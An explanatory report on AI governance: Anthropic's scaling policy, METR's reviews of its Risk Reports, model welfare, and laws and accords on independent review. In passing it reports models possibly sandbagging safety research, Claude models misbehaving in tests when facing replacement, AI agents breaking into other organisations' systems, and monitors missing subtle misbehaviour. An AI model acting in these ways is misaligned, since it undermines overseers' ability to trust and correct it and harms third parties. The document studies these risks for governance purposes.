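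The trust gained more influence in April 2026. It can now request an outside review of a Risk Report, must approve the choice of reviewers, and receives regular briefings (Anthropic, 2026). The trustees can therefore start a review that the managers don't want, although the policy lets Anthropic keep the results private.

Employees can also see much of the evidence. At least 200 of them must receive the full Risk Report, and everyone with ordinary clearance gets a version with few redactions. Until July, the policy entitled everyone with ordinary clearance to the full version. Anthropic said it changed this because the company had grown and some of the information was sensitive. Employees' comments on a draft go to the board and the trust, which gives critics a partial right to put their views on record. Unlike NASA's procedure for formal dissent, the policy does not require anyone to answer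 those comments.

An employee who thinks the company has broken the policy can report it, anonymously if they prefer, to the officer or to at least one executive who does not report to the officer. Anthropic must investigate promptly, document what it finds, correct any breach it confirms and protect the employee from retaliation. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports, including rejected ones, and Anthropic must promptly tell it about any confirmed breach that creates a material safety risk. In March 2026 Anthropic also published a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach, which could help people who are unsure and don't want to accuse a colleague.

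If the complaint concerns the officer, one of the people who receive it must be a director. The policy has no similar rule for complaints about the chief executive, although the officer and the alternative executive may both work for him. An employee who believed the chief executive had pressed the officer into approving a launch would have good reason to want to go directly to the board.

About once a year, an outside firm or group must check whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. The check does not cover whether Anthropic's decisions were good.

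### METR's October review

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. The report covered February to July and ran to 186 pages, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal security blog ai.rud.is. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a gap in its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse that it had missed for eleven months.

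Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its argument about misalignment on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Others are that the models are very unlikely to have severe hidden faults in their aims, and that Anthropic would probably limit the damage if they did. One danger the report considers is that a model might deliberately do slightly worse work across many safety research tasks, which would be hard to tell from ordinary mistakes.

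METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, reviewed one section of Anthropic's Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight. They based it only on the internal version of the report, so they checked Anthropic's written reasoning but did not inspect its systems.

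The outside reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and put less weight on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk.

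The two judgements are compatible, because a model with limited abilities may pose little risk even without good evidence that it has the aims Anthropic intended. If the low risk depends on those limits, the case for it weakens with each more capable model, and Anthropic will need much better evidence about its models' aims. Jurkovic and colleagues judged the models as they stood in July, and Anthropic released a more capable one in November.

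METR became more worried after seeing evidence that Anthropic had withheld from the public. Examples in the internal report led the reviewers to believe that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic has since acknowledged in a filing to US financial regulators on 26 October that its monitoring does not cover every deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*.

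The same filing warned that AI systems assigned to assess other models had sometimes misbehaved themselves, which casts doubt on the reassurance their reviews can offer. The August Risk Report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which may find errors that people missed but can hardly count as independent.

Anthropic could veto METR's review or remove any part of it. It did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing the company's comments, but these changes did not affect its conclusions. The power to veto can still influence what a reviewer writes. The terms also gave METR less freedom than the Responsible Scaling Policy gives reviewers in a full outside review. Those reviewers must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them.

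METR has some financial protection from the companies it assesses because it is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. However, those companies give it access to their models and free use of them, which it also relies on for its own research and engineering. A company that disliked METR's findings could withdraw either.

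### Anthropic's answer, and a second review

Anthropic defended its approach to outside review more fully in November, after METR published a much deeper study of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR had received internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on well-specified tasks, and thought much of the increase came from AI.

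METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. The reviewers could publish their main conclusions freely, and they included a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss.

McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that revealing the causes of the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and help other developers go faster, which would increase the dangers that worried METR.

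That is a good reason to hide a training technique but a much weaker one to hide evidence that monitoring fails, unless the details would help a model or an attacker avoid detection. Outsiders cannot see what kind of material Anthropic removed, so they have to rely on METR's descriptions. This makes a reviewer's right to describe what is missing nearly as important as its access.

METR's findings also bear on when outside review is required. Under the policy, Anthropic must get outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that readers need to judge the risk. Any one of the officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust can decide that the omissions are that serious. But a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed a threshold for automating AI research. One way a model can cross it is if AI capabilities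 improve at twice the earlier rate and automation is a plausible cause.

METR had already criticised the company's reasoning on this subject. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Nine months later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but said they might already have crossed the threshold.

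On 9 November Anthropic published a safety report concluding that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. The next day it told financial regulators that the company had met it, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both can be true, since one statement concerns a single model and the other the company's overall progress. thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, considers the report's conclusion about the model unjustified, given how much METR thought AI was accelerating Anthropic's work.

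The distinction could decide whether the next Risk Report, due by mid-February 2027, must go to outside reviewers. The policy's plan for a company that has reached the threshold includes outside review of its Risk Reports, so the natural reading is that the next one needs it. But if no single model is highly capable, Anthropic could argue that the compulsory rule doesn't apply. The officer decides how to interpret the policy where it is unclear, and should put this decision in writing.

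Even a full outside review starts only after the chief executive and the safety officer have approved the report. Anthropic sends the report to outside reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust. METR's October review appeared more than two months after the Risk Report. Anthropic wants to move towards finishing outside reviews before the board and the trust consider a report, which would give the directors an independent opinion while they can still question the decision.

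Amodei has also committed the company to "embedded evaluators", outsiders with access similar to an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he reports that this work has begun and proposes making such evaluators part of American law. Embedded evaluators should learn about problems much earlier than someone who receives a finished report.

### Whether a model can be harmed

So far the reviewers have been concerned with harm to people. A few researchers also ask whether AI models have welfare, meaning that things can go better or worse for the model itself. Nobody knows whether they do. Some theories of consciousness tie it to how a system processes information, which a computer could in principle reproduce, while others tie it to living bodies, which would mean that current models are not conscious.

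A model's own statements are poor evidence of whether it has feelings. Developers train models on human writing, so a model can produce a convincing description of fear whether or not it feels anything. They can also train it to deny having feelings, so a denial is no better evidence. Researchers can look inside a model for structures that a theory associates with consciousness, but they disagree about which theory is right.

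In 2024 Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* that there was a realistic possibility of some AI systems soon being conscious or having enough agency to matter morally, though they did not argue that existing models were conscious. They recommended that companies acknowledge the issue, assess models for signs of consciousness and agency, and develop policies for treating them appropriately. As a first step, each company should appoint an AI welfare officer to take responsibility for the subject. They suggested that companies could borrow from existing systems of research ethics, including the committees that review animal experiments.

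### What Anthropic's welfare staff have done

Kyle Fish, who co-wrote the report, joined Anthropic in 2024 to work on model welfare. In May 2025 the company published a welfare assessment of Claude Opus 4 in the safety report released with the model. Researchers gave the model choices between tasks and recorded what it picked. They also looked for apparent distress or enjoyment in its conversations. The model tended to avoid harmful tasks and showed apparent distress when users persistently asked for harmful material.

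These results are hard to interpret. Anthropic trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, so a model's avoidance of them may show only that the training worked. Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit led by Long, interviewed the same model separately and warned against taking its statements about itself at face value.

In August 2025 Anthropic let Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 end conversations in its consumer chat apps when users were persistently abusive. The models were to do this only if the user asked or as a last resort, after several attempts to redirect the conversation. They were not to do it when someone might be about to hurt themselves or others. Users could start a new chat immediately, so they lost little even if the models felt nothing.

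In November 2025 Anthropic made commitments about the models it retires. It would keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, so that retirement need not be irreversible. It would also interview each model before retirement and record any preferences about future models, without promising to act on them. Welfare was one reason for the commitments. Another was that some Claude models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement, and Anthropic hoped that making retirement less final would reduce that risk.

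Welfare assessments have continued. The November 2026 safety report on Mythos 5.2 includes one, in which thezvi found few surprises.

### Before an experiment or after it

Suppose safety researchers want to test whether a model will deceive them to avoid being deleted, by telling it thousands of times that they are about to delete it. The test could reveal a serious danger to people. If models can suffer, it could also cause suffering on a large scale.

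The Responsible Scaling Policy does not require the researchers to consult the welfare staff before a distressing experiment. It covers catastrophic risks to people and gives welfare staff no role. Anthropic's main public statements on welfare describe research, assessments of models it has already trained, and measures for models in use or about to be retired. Assessing a trained model can change how the company treats it later, but not the experiments and training that produced it. On the public evidence, consulting welfare staff before such experiments is optional, though colleagues may well consult them informally and Anthropic may have internal rules it has not published.

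Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character and behaviour the company wants the model to have. In it, Anthropic promises to seek Claude's feedback on major decisions that might affect it, but the company decides which decisions are major. A model trained to be helpful may also agree to almost anything, which is one reason to consult a person whose job is to consider its interests.

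The ability to end abusive conversations doesn't fill the gap either, since Anthropic introduced it for consumer chats rather than laboratory experiments.

A formal requirement would have drawbacks. Many safety tests depend on pressuring or deceiving a model, and a welfare reviewer with a veto could block a test that would have protected people. Under a more modest rule, researchers would send the welfare staff a short description of any experiment designed to produce apparent distress, and the staff would have a few days to suggest changes, such as fewer repetitions. The staff could not block the test, because the researchers could reject the advice if they recorded why.

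### Is the work premature?

Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, argued in August 2025 that studying model welfare is premature and dangerous. He worried about harm to people as much as wasted effort. Users already form strong attachments to chatbots, and a company that treats its product as if it has feelings may encourage delusions or persuade people to campaign for the rights of software.

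The lawsuits over ChatGPT show that the danger to users is real. That is a good reason not to announce that a chatbot has feelings or design it to appear to have them. It is a weaker argument against quiet research, which could equally produce evidence that models feel nothing. Long, Sebo and colleagues warned about both treating an object as a being with interests and making the opposite mistake.

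They respond to the charge of acting too early by arguing that companies will need methods and policies before they have certainty. If a developer waits until most experts agree that models can suffer, it may already be running millions of copies and depending on them for its income. Its managers would then have a strong reason to reject the evidence.

Another objection is that concern for models takes money and attention from people whom AI harms now. A company could also use that concern to appear caring while it neglects its users. On the first point, keeping old weights and employing a few researchers cost little compared with training a frontier model. Anthropic also made an exception for people in danger when it let models end conversations, so it put human welfare first where the two conflicted. The second point is harder to dismiss, because a reputation for kindness to machines may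 be good for business. That is a reason for the welfare staff to publish their methods and let outsiders repeat their tests.

### How the two roles compare

| | Responsible Scaling Officer | Welfare staff |
|---|---|---|
| Formal mandate | Duties set out in a public policy that the board approves | None in that policy |
| Power before a decision | Concurrence, shared with the chief executive | No published right to be consulted |
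| What reaches the board | Risk Reports, colleagues' comments and updates on alleged breaches | No published reporting requirement |
| Outside review | Compulsory for some Risk Reports | At the company's discretion |

Much of this difference is justified. The evidence that advanced models could harm people is far stronger than the evidence that anyone could harm a model, and a speculative concern should not delay work that protects users. But while weak evidence is a reason not to give welfare staff a veto, it is hardly a reason to keep them from seeing an experiment in advance and recording an opinion.

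Welfare staff are also in a weaker position than safety staff if they disagree with a manager. A safety researcher who thinks the company has broken the Responsible Scaling Policy can cite a rule, report the breach and expect the board to hear about it. A welfare researcher who objects to an experiment has no comparable public rule and has to rely on colleagues' goodwill.

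## Legal duties and public commitments to consult independent reviewers

European law requires companies to consult one kind of in-house reviewer, the data protection officer, who advises on privacy rules and checks whether the company follows them. Many AI developers have one because they handle large amounts of European users' personal data. None of the main AI rules gives safety or welfare staff an equally secure position. Laws in California, New York and the EU rely more on published policies, outside evaluators and protection for staff who report dangers, as does an agreement that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

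### The data protection officer

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has defined the data protection officer's position since 2018. Under Article 35, a company must write an impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk, and must seek the officer's advice on the assessment. For example, if a chatbot developer wanted to scan conversations for signs of depression, its assessment would explain why it needed the scan, how scanning could harm users and how the company would protect them. The officer would comment before the scanning began.

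Article 38 requires the company to involve the officer "properly and in a timely manner" in every issue concerning personal data, not only these assessments, and to provide the resources and access the officer needs. Managers may not tell the officer how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management. These protections are strong by the standards of internal audit, although the company still chooses and pays the officer.

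The officer's opinion is only advice. But if the assessment shows that the risk would stay high despite the company's safeguards, the company must consult the national privacy regulator before it goes ahead. The regulator normally has eight weeks to reply, or 14 in complex cases. It can ban the plan, so nobody inside the company needs a veto. The weakness of this arrangement is that the company itself judges how much risk remains.

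The GDPR does not explicitly require a company to record why it rejected its data protection officer's advice. In guidelines revised in 2017, the EU's privacy regulators recommended that companies do so, and asked for a written justification in the impact assessment itself. They also said that an officer who disagrees should be able to raise the objection with top management. This is close to formal dissent, but the guidelines do not require anyone to respond.

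An officer may hold another job in the company if it creates no conflict of interest. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2023 that officers may not have a second role in which they decide why and how the company processes personal data, since they would then be checking their own decisions. The case concerned X-FAB Dresden, a German chipmaker whose data protection officer also chaired the works council that represented its employees. The court left the facts to the German courts, which decided that the two posts were incompatible. Other reviewing jobs can cause the same problem. In 2020 Belgium's regulator fined a company €50,000 because its officer also ran the compliance, risk management and audit departments.

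Breaking the rules on data protection officers can cost a company up to €10 million or 2 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. When European regulators surveyed organisations and their officers in 2023, they found that many officers were well placed to do their job, but others lacked resources or did not report to top management. The job also covers only personal data, so a company that wants to train a model capable of hacking power stations may have no legal reason to ask its officer about the hacking.

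### SB 53 in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these roughly as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in one incident.

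Under SB 53, the framework must explain how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding to release a model or use it extensively internally. It must also cover the use of outside evaluators and the internal governance that makes staff follow the procedures. But the company designs those procedures, and the law does not require it to get any particular reviewer's agreement.

SB 53 has more force once a company has made a commitment, because large developers must follow their own frameworks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a framework commits the company to consulting a safety committee before every release, bypassing the committee breaks the law, but a vague commitment is hard to enforce. OpenAI's compliance framework is so loose about when its Safety Advisory Group must contribute that it would be hard to punish the company for leaving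 the group out. Because specific commitments are easier to enforce, the law also gives companies a reason to promise less.

In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices in carrying out SB 53 to affect AI governance around the world, so how strictly the state reads such wording will matter elsewhere.

### Which staff SB 53 protects

SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53, or use a contract to prevent them from reporting it. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them or a colleague with the authority to investigate.

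Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel. Anyone who files a report gets monthly updates on the investigation, and the company's officers and directors see the reports and responses at least once a quarter. The company does not have to show a report to an officer or director accused in it.

In court, the employee must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons. This rule could help where an employee's objection and dismissal came close together but nobody can prove a connection, as with Ryan Beiermeister at OpenAI. However, she reportedly opposed erotic chats, which are unlikely to count as a catastrophic risk. A clinician who warns that a chatbot makes lonely people dependent would probably also have to rely on general employment law. California's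 general whistleblower law covers all employees, but mainly when they report a suspected breach of the law, and much of what worries a clinician is legal.

SB 53's special protection also covers staff only when they tell a short list of people. Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, two of the safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. Even if they are right, the protection would probably not help them, because a nonprofit evaluator is neither a public authority nor part of the company. This gap will matter more as outside evaluators move into AI companies and depend on conversations with staff. The legislature could close it by adding evaluators who have signed a confidentiality agreement with the company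 to the list.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks and the loss of human control over AI. Developers can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

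That chapter is more specific than SB 53 about who does what. A company assigns some managers to own the risks, an executive to monitor them, and internal audit or a similar body to provide assurance, roughly as in the three-lines model. A board committee or another independent body oversees the whole system. The monitoring executive may not also be in charge of research or product development, much as the Court of Justice ruled that a data protection officer may not decide how the company uses data. Anthropic would have had trouble meeting this condition with its 2024 safety officer, who was also chief science officer. Signatories must also provide enough staff, money, information and computing power for the work.

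The Code comes closest of the AI rules to requiring independent advice before a release. For each systemic risk, both the company's own staff and qualified outside evaluators must test the model. The company may skip the outside testing if the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed an assessment, or if the company has searched properly and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception is reasonable because few organisations can do the work, but a company that starts looking late could also use it.

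A test of the finished model can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such a test could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo works as an evaluator inside AI companies and so benefits from this argument, but it is correct, because OpenAI's agents broke in during an internal test, before there was a release for outsiders to review.

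The company makes the final decision and must justify it in a report to the Commission's AI Office. Evaluators cannot stop a release. Under the AI Act, the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Those powers come from the Act rather than the Code, so a signatory that departs from the Code can still argue that it complied with the law in another way.

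Under the Code, a sign of a healthy risk culture is that workers who inform the authorities about systemic risks do not face retaliation. This is weaker than a ban on retaliation, which the EU's whistleblower directive provides. Since August 2026, the directive has covered people who report breaches of the AI Act, including contractors and former employees. It protects many people whom SB 53 leaves out, but only if they report a breach of the law.

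### New York's law and California's auditors

New York's RAISE Act is similar to SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with legislators, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours to a new state office. The fine is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act does not specifically protect AI safety staff, but New York's general labour law already protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, even if their job has nothing to do with risk.

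On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California bills on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 lets the state approve organisations as independent verifiers. From 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who audits a company's compliance with the state's AI laws to register first. Newsom has since ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year. Neither bill requires a developer to commission an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, though having one may reduce the developer's legal liability.

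AB 1405 is useful because it defines independence. Auditors may not accept an audit if they have a financial or business interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They may not check their own earlier work, or assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the audited company within the past 12 months. They must also keep their reports and evidence for at least ten years.

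California's SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September, requires operators of companion chatbots to have independent child-safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. Lehane (2026), writing for OpenAI, which supported the bill, says in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the law also requires risk assessments and parental controls. At Meta, managers reportedly refused staff who had pushed for parental controls on chatbots. Under a law like this, those staff would not need to persuade the managers.

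### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *A ‘Morally Binding’ White House Accord on AI Safety*, who blogs as thezvi, notes that Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not visibly sign. The two-page document asks each company to do four things:

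- monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure they do not hack other systems
- empower an internal team to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls
- designate an independent committee of directors to receive the reports and see that the company acts on them

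The line about hacking came after Anthropic reported four cases of Claude models entering other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta disclosed incidents of their own, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

The accord covers training as well, unlike the usual review before a release. But it concerns whether controls work and does not require any reviewer to give an opinion on a particular decision. An auditor could confirm that a company's monitoring is excellent without learning that the company plans to release a model its safety staff oppose. The accord also gives the internal team no power to stop anything and does not require it to be separate from the people who build the models.

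Trump called the accord "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord has no penalty, no standards for auditors and no duty to publish their reports. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, considers the missing definition of independence the main gap. She says a company could hire the firm that designed its controls, limit the audit to the safest subjects and announce a favourable result. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter standards, but the accord's text would allow this.

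The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the White House announced that the six companies had agreed to form the internal team, hire an auditor and publish a plan for their technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027. The commitment on directors is softer. Each company "will aim to" have its independent board committee review compliance by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline to finish. A company can therefore meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract.

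### What the companies have arranged

Anthropic and OpenAI have published the most about their auditors. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that its embedded evaluators included a team from METR, which would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

Accenture is the least independent of the three. Anthropic pays it directly for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations, calls for evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the companies they examine, a condition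 Accenture does not meet. Accenture is large enough not to need Anthropic's fee, but its managers may not want to upset a business partner. This is less worrying because Anthropic also uses METR, which can report what Accenture leaves out.

thezvi thinks OpenAI's November agreements with four outside assessors plausibly fulfil the accord even though they fall short of what Altman had promised, which shows how little the accord demands. Mowshowitz also argues that OpenAI's existing board committee on safety was either uninformed or failed to act in the events around Hugging Face, so having one achieves little unless staff tell it about problems.

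Much less is public about the other signatories. The open letter cites posts by Musk and by Demis Hassabis, who leads Google's AI laboratory, in support of embedded evaluators, but these posts are not contracts. The auditor in Meta's settlement with the states would not meet the accord's requirement, because that auditor reviews teenagers' use of Meta's apps rather than controls on frontier models.

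### Four questions for each set of rules

| | Must the company consult an independent reviewer before a decision? | Can anyone veto it? | What written record must there be? | What is the penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Yes, the data protection officer, on personal data | The regulator, but not the officer | An impact assessment for high-risk uses | Up to €10 million or 2% of turnover |
| SB 53 | Only if its own framework promises this | No | A public framework, a report on each new model and regular summaries of internal risks for the state | Up to $1 million per violation |
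| EU Code of Practice | Yes, outside evaluators before a release, with exceptions | Not the evaluators, but the Commission can restrict a model under the AI Act | A report to the AI Office that justifies the decision | None in the Code, but up to 3% of turnover or €15 million under the AI Act |
| RAISE Act | Only if its own framework promises this | No | A public framework and incident reports | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
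| White House accord | No | No | Reports to a board committee | None |

None of these rules gives a reviewer inside the company a veto. The European rules leave the power to stop a project with a public authority, which has no financial stake in the launch but may learn of the danger late. The American rules leave the decision entirely to the company.

### Voluntary or binding

Voluntary rules are quick to agree on and easy to change. Meta signed the accord, though it had not signed the EU Code, and within ten weeks the companies had agreed to dates for carrying it out. AI also changes so fast that a law requiring specific tests could be out of date within months. National Law Review makes a similar argument, suggesting that a duty to have effective controls and independent testing would stay current longer than detailed technical rules.

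Binding rules may also favour the largest companies, which can afford lawyers and auditors. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies could use safety fears to lobby for rules that keep competitors out. A revenue threshold like the one in SB 53 addresses much of this concern because it exempts small developers from the most expensive duties.

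Besides making four commitments, the companies that signed the accord agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which they had feared might break competition law. Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* suggests that the agreement to meet could be the most important part of the accord, although the commitments go little further than what leading developers had already promised. The meetings could produce a common definition of an independent auditor, but the companies that hire the auditors would write it. Some officials also distrust the most experienced evaluators. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, reports that members of the administration had been sceptical of such groups because of their perceived ideology.

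The main weakness of a voluntary promise is that a company can withdraw it when keeping it hurts the business. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026 because competitors were moving ahead, and a binding rule that also covered those competitors would have weakened that reason. OpenAI has also come to support binding rules. In September, Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, called for mandatory national safety rules, including independent assessments, and acknowledged that the leading laboratories now largely set their own rules. OpenAI may hope that a national law will be milder than some state laws, but Lehane wanted states to keep legislating until Congress acts, and OpenAI endorsed bills that it had not supported before.

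Existing law may make the accord slightly less voluntary than it looks. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and a company that falsely advertised an independent audit would be taking a legal risk. According to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the White House task force on AI, has suggested that auditors report to boards while officials remain able to check compliance themselves. This is only a suggestion so far, but it would be an improvement.

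The case for binding rules is much stronger for consultation procedures than for technical standards. The GDPR requires a company to consult a protected adviser in time, but leaves most technical choices, such as which encryption to use, to the company. An AI law could similarly require a developer to consult a named safety reviewer before a large training run, a new internal deployment or a release, and to record its reasons if it rejects the advice. Engineers could change their tests every week without breaking such a law. Complying would take the company some time before each decision, and might embarrass it if the file later became public.
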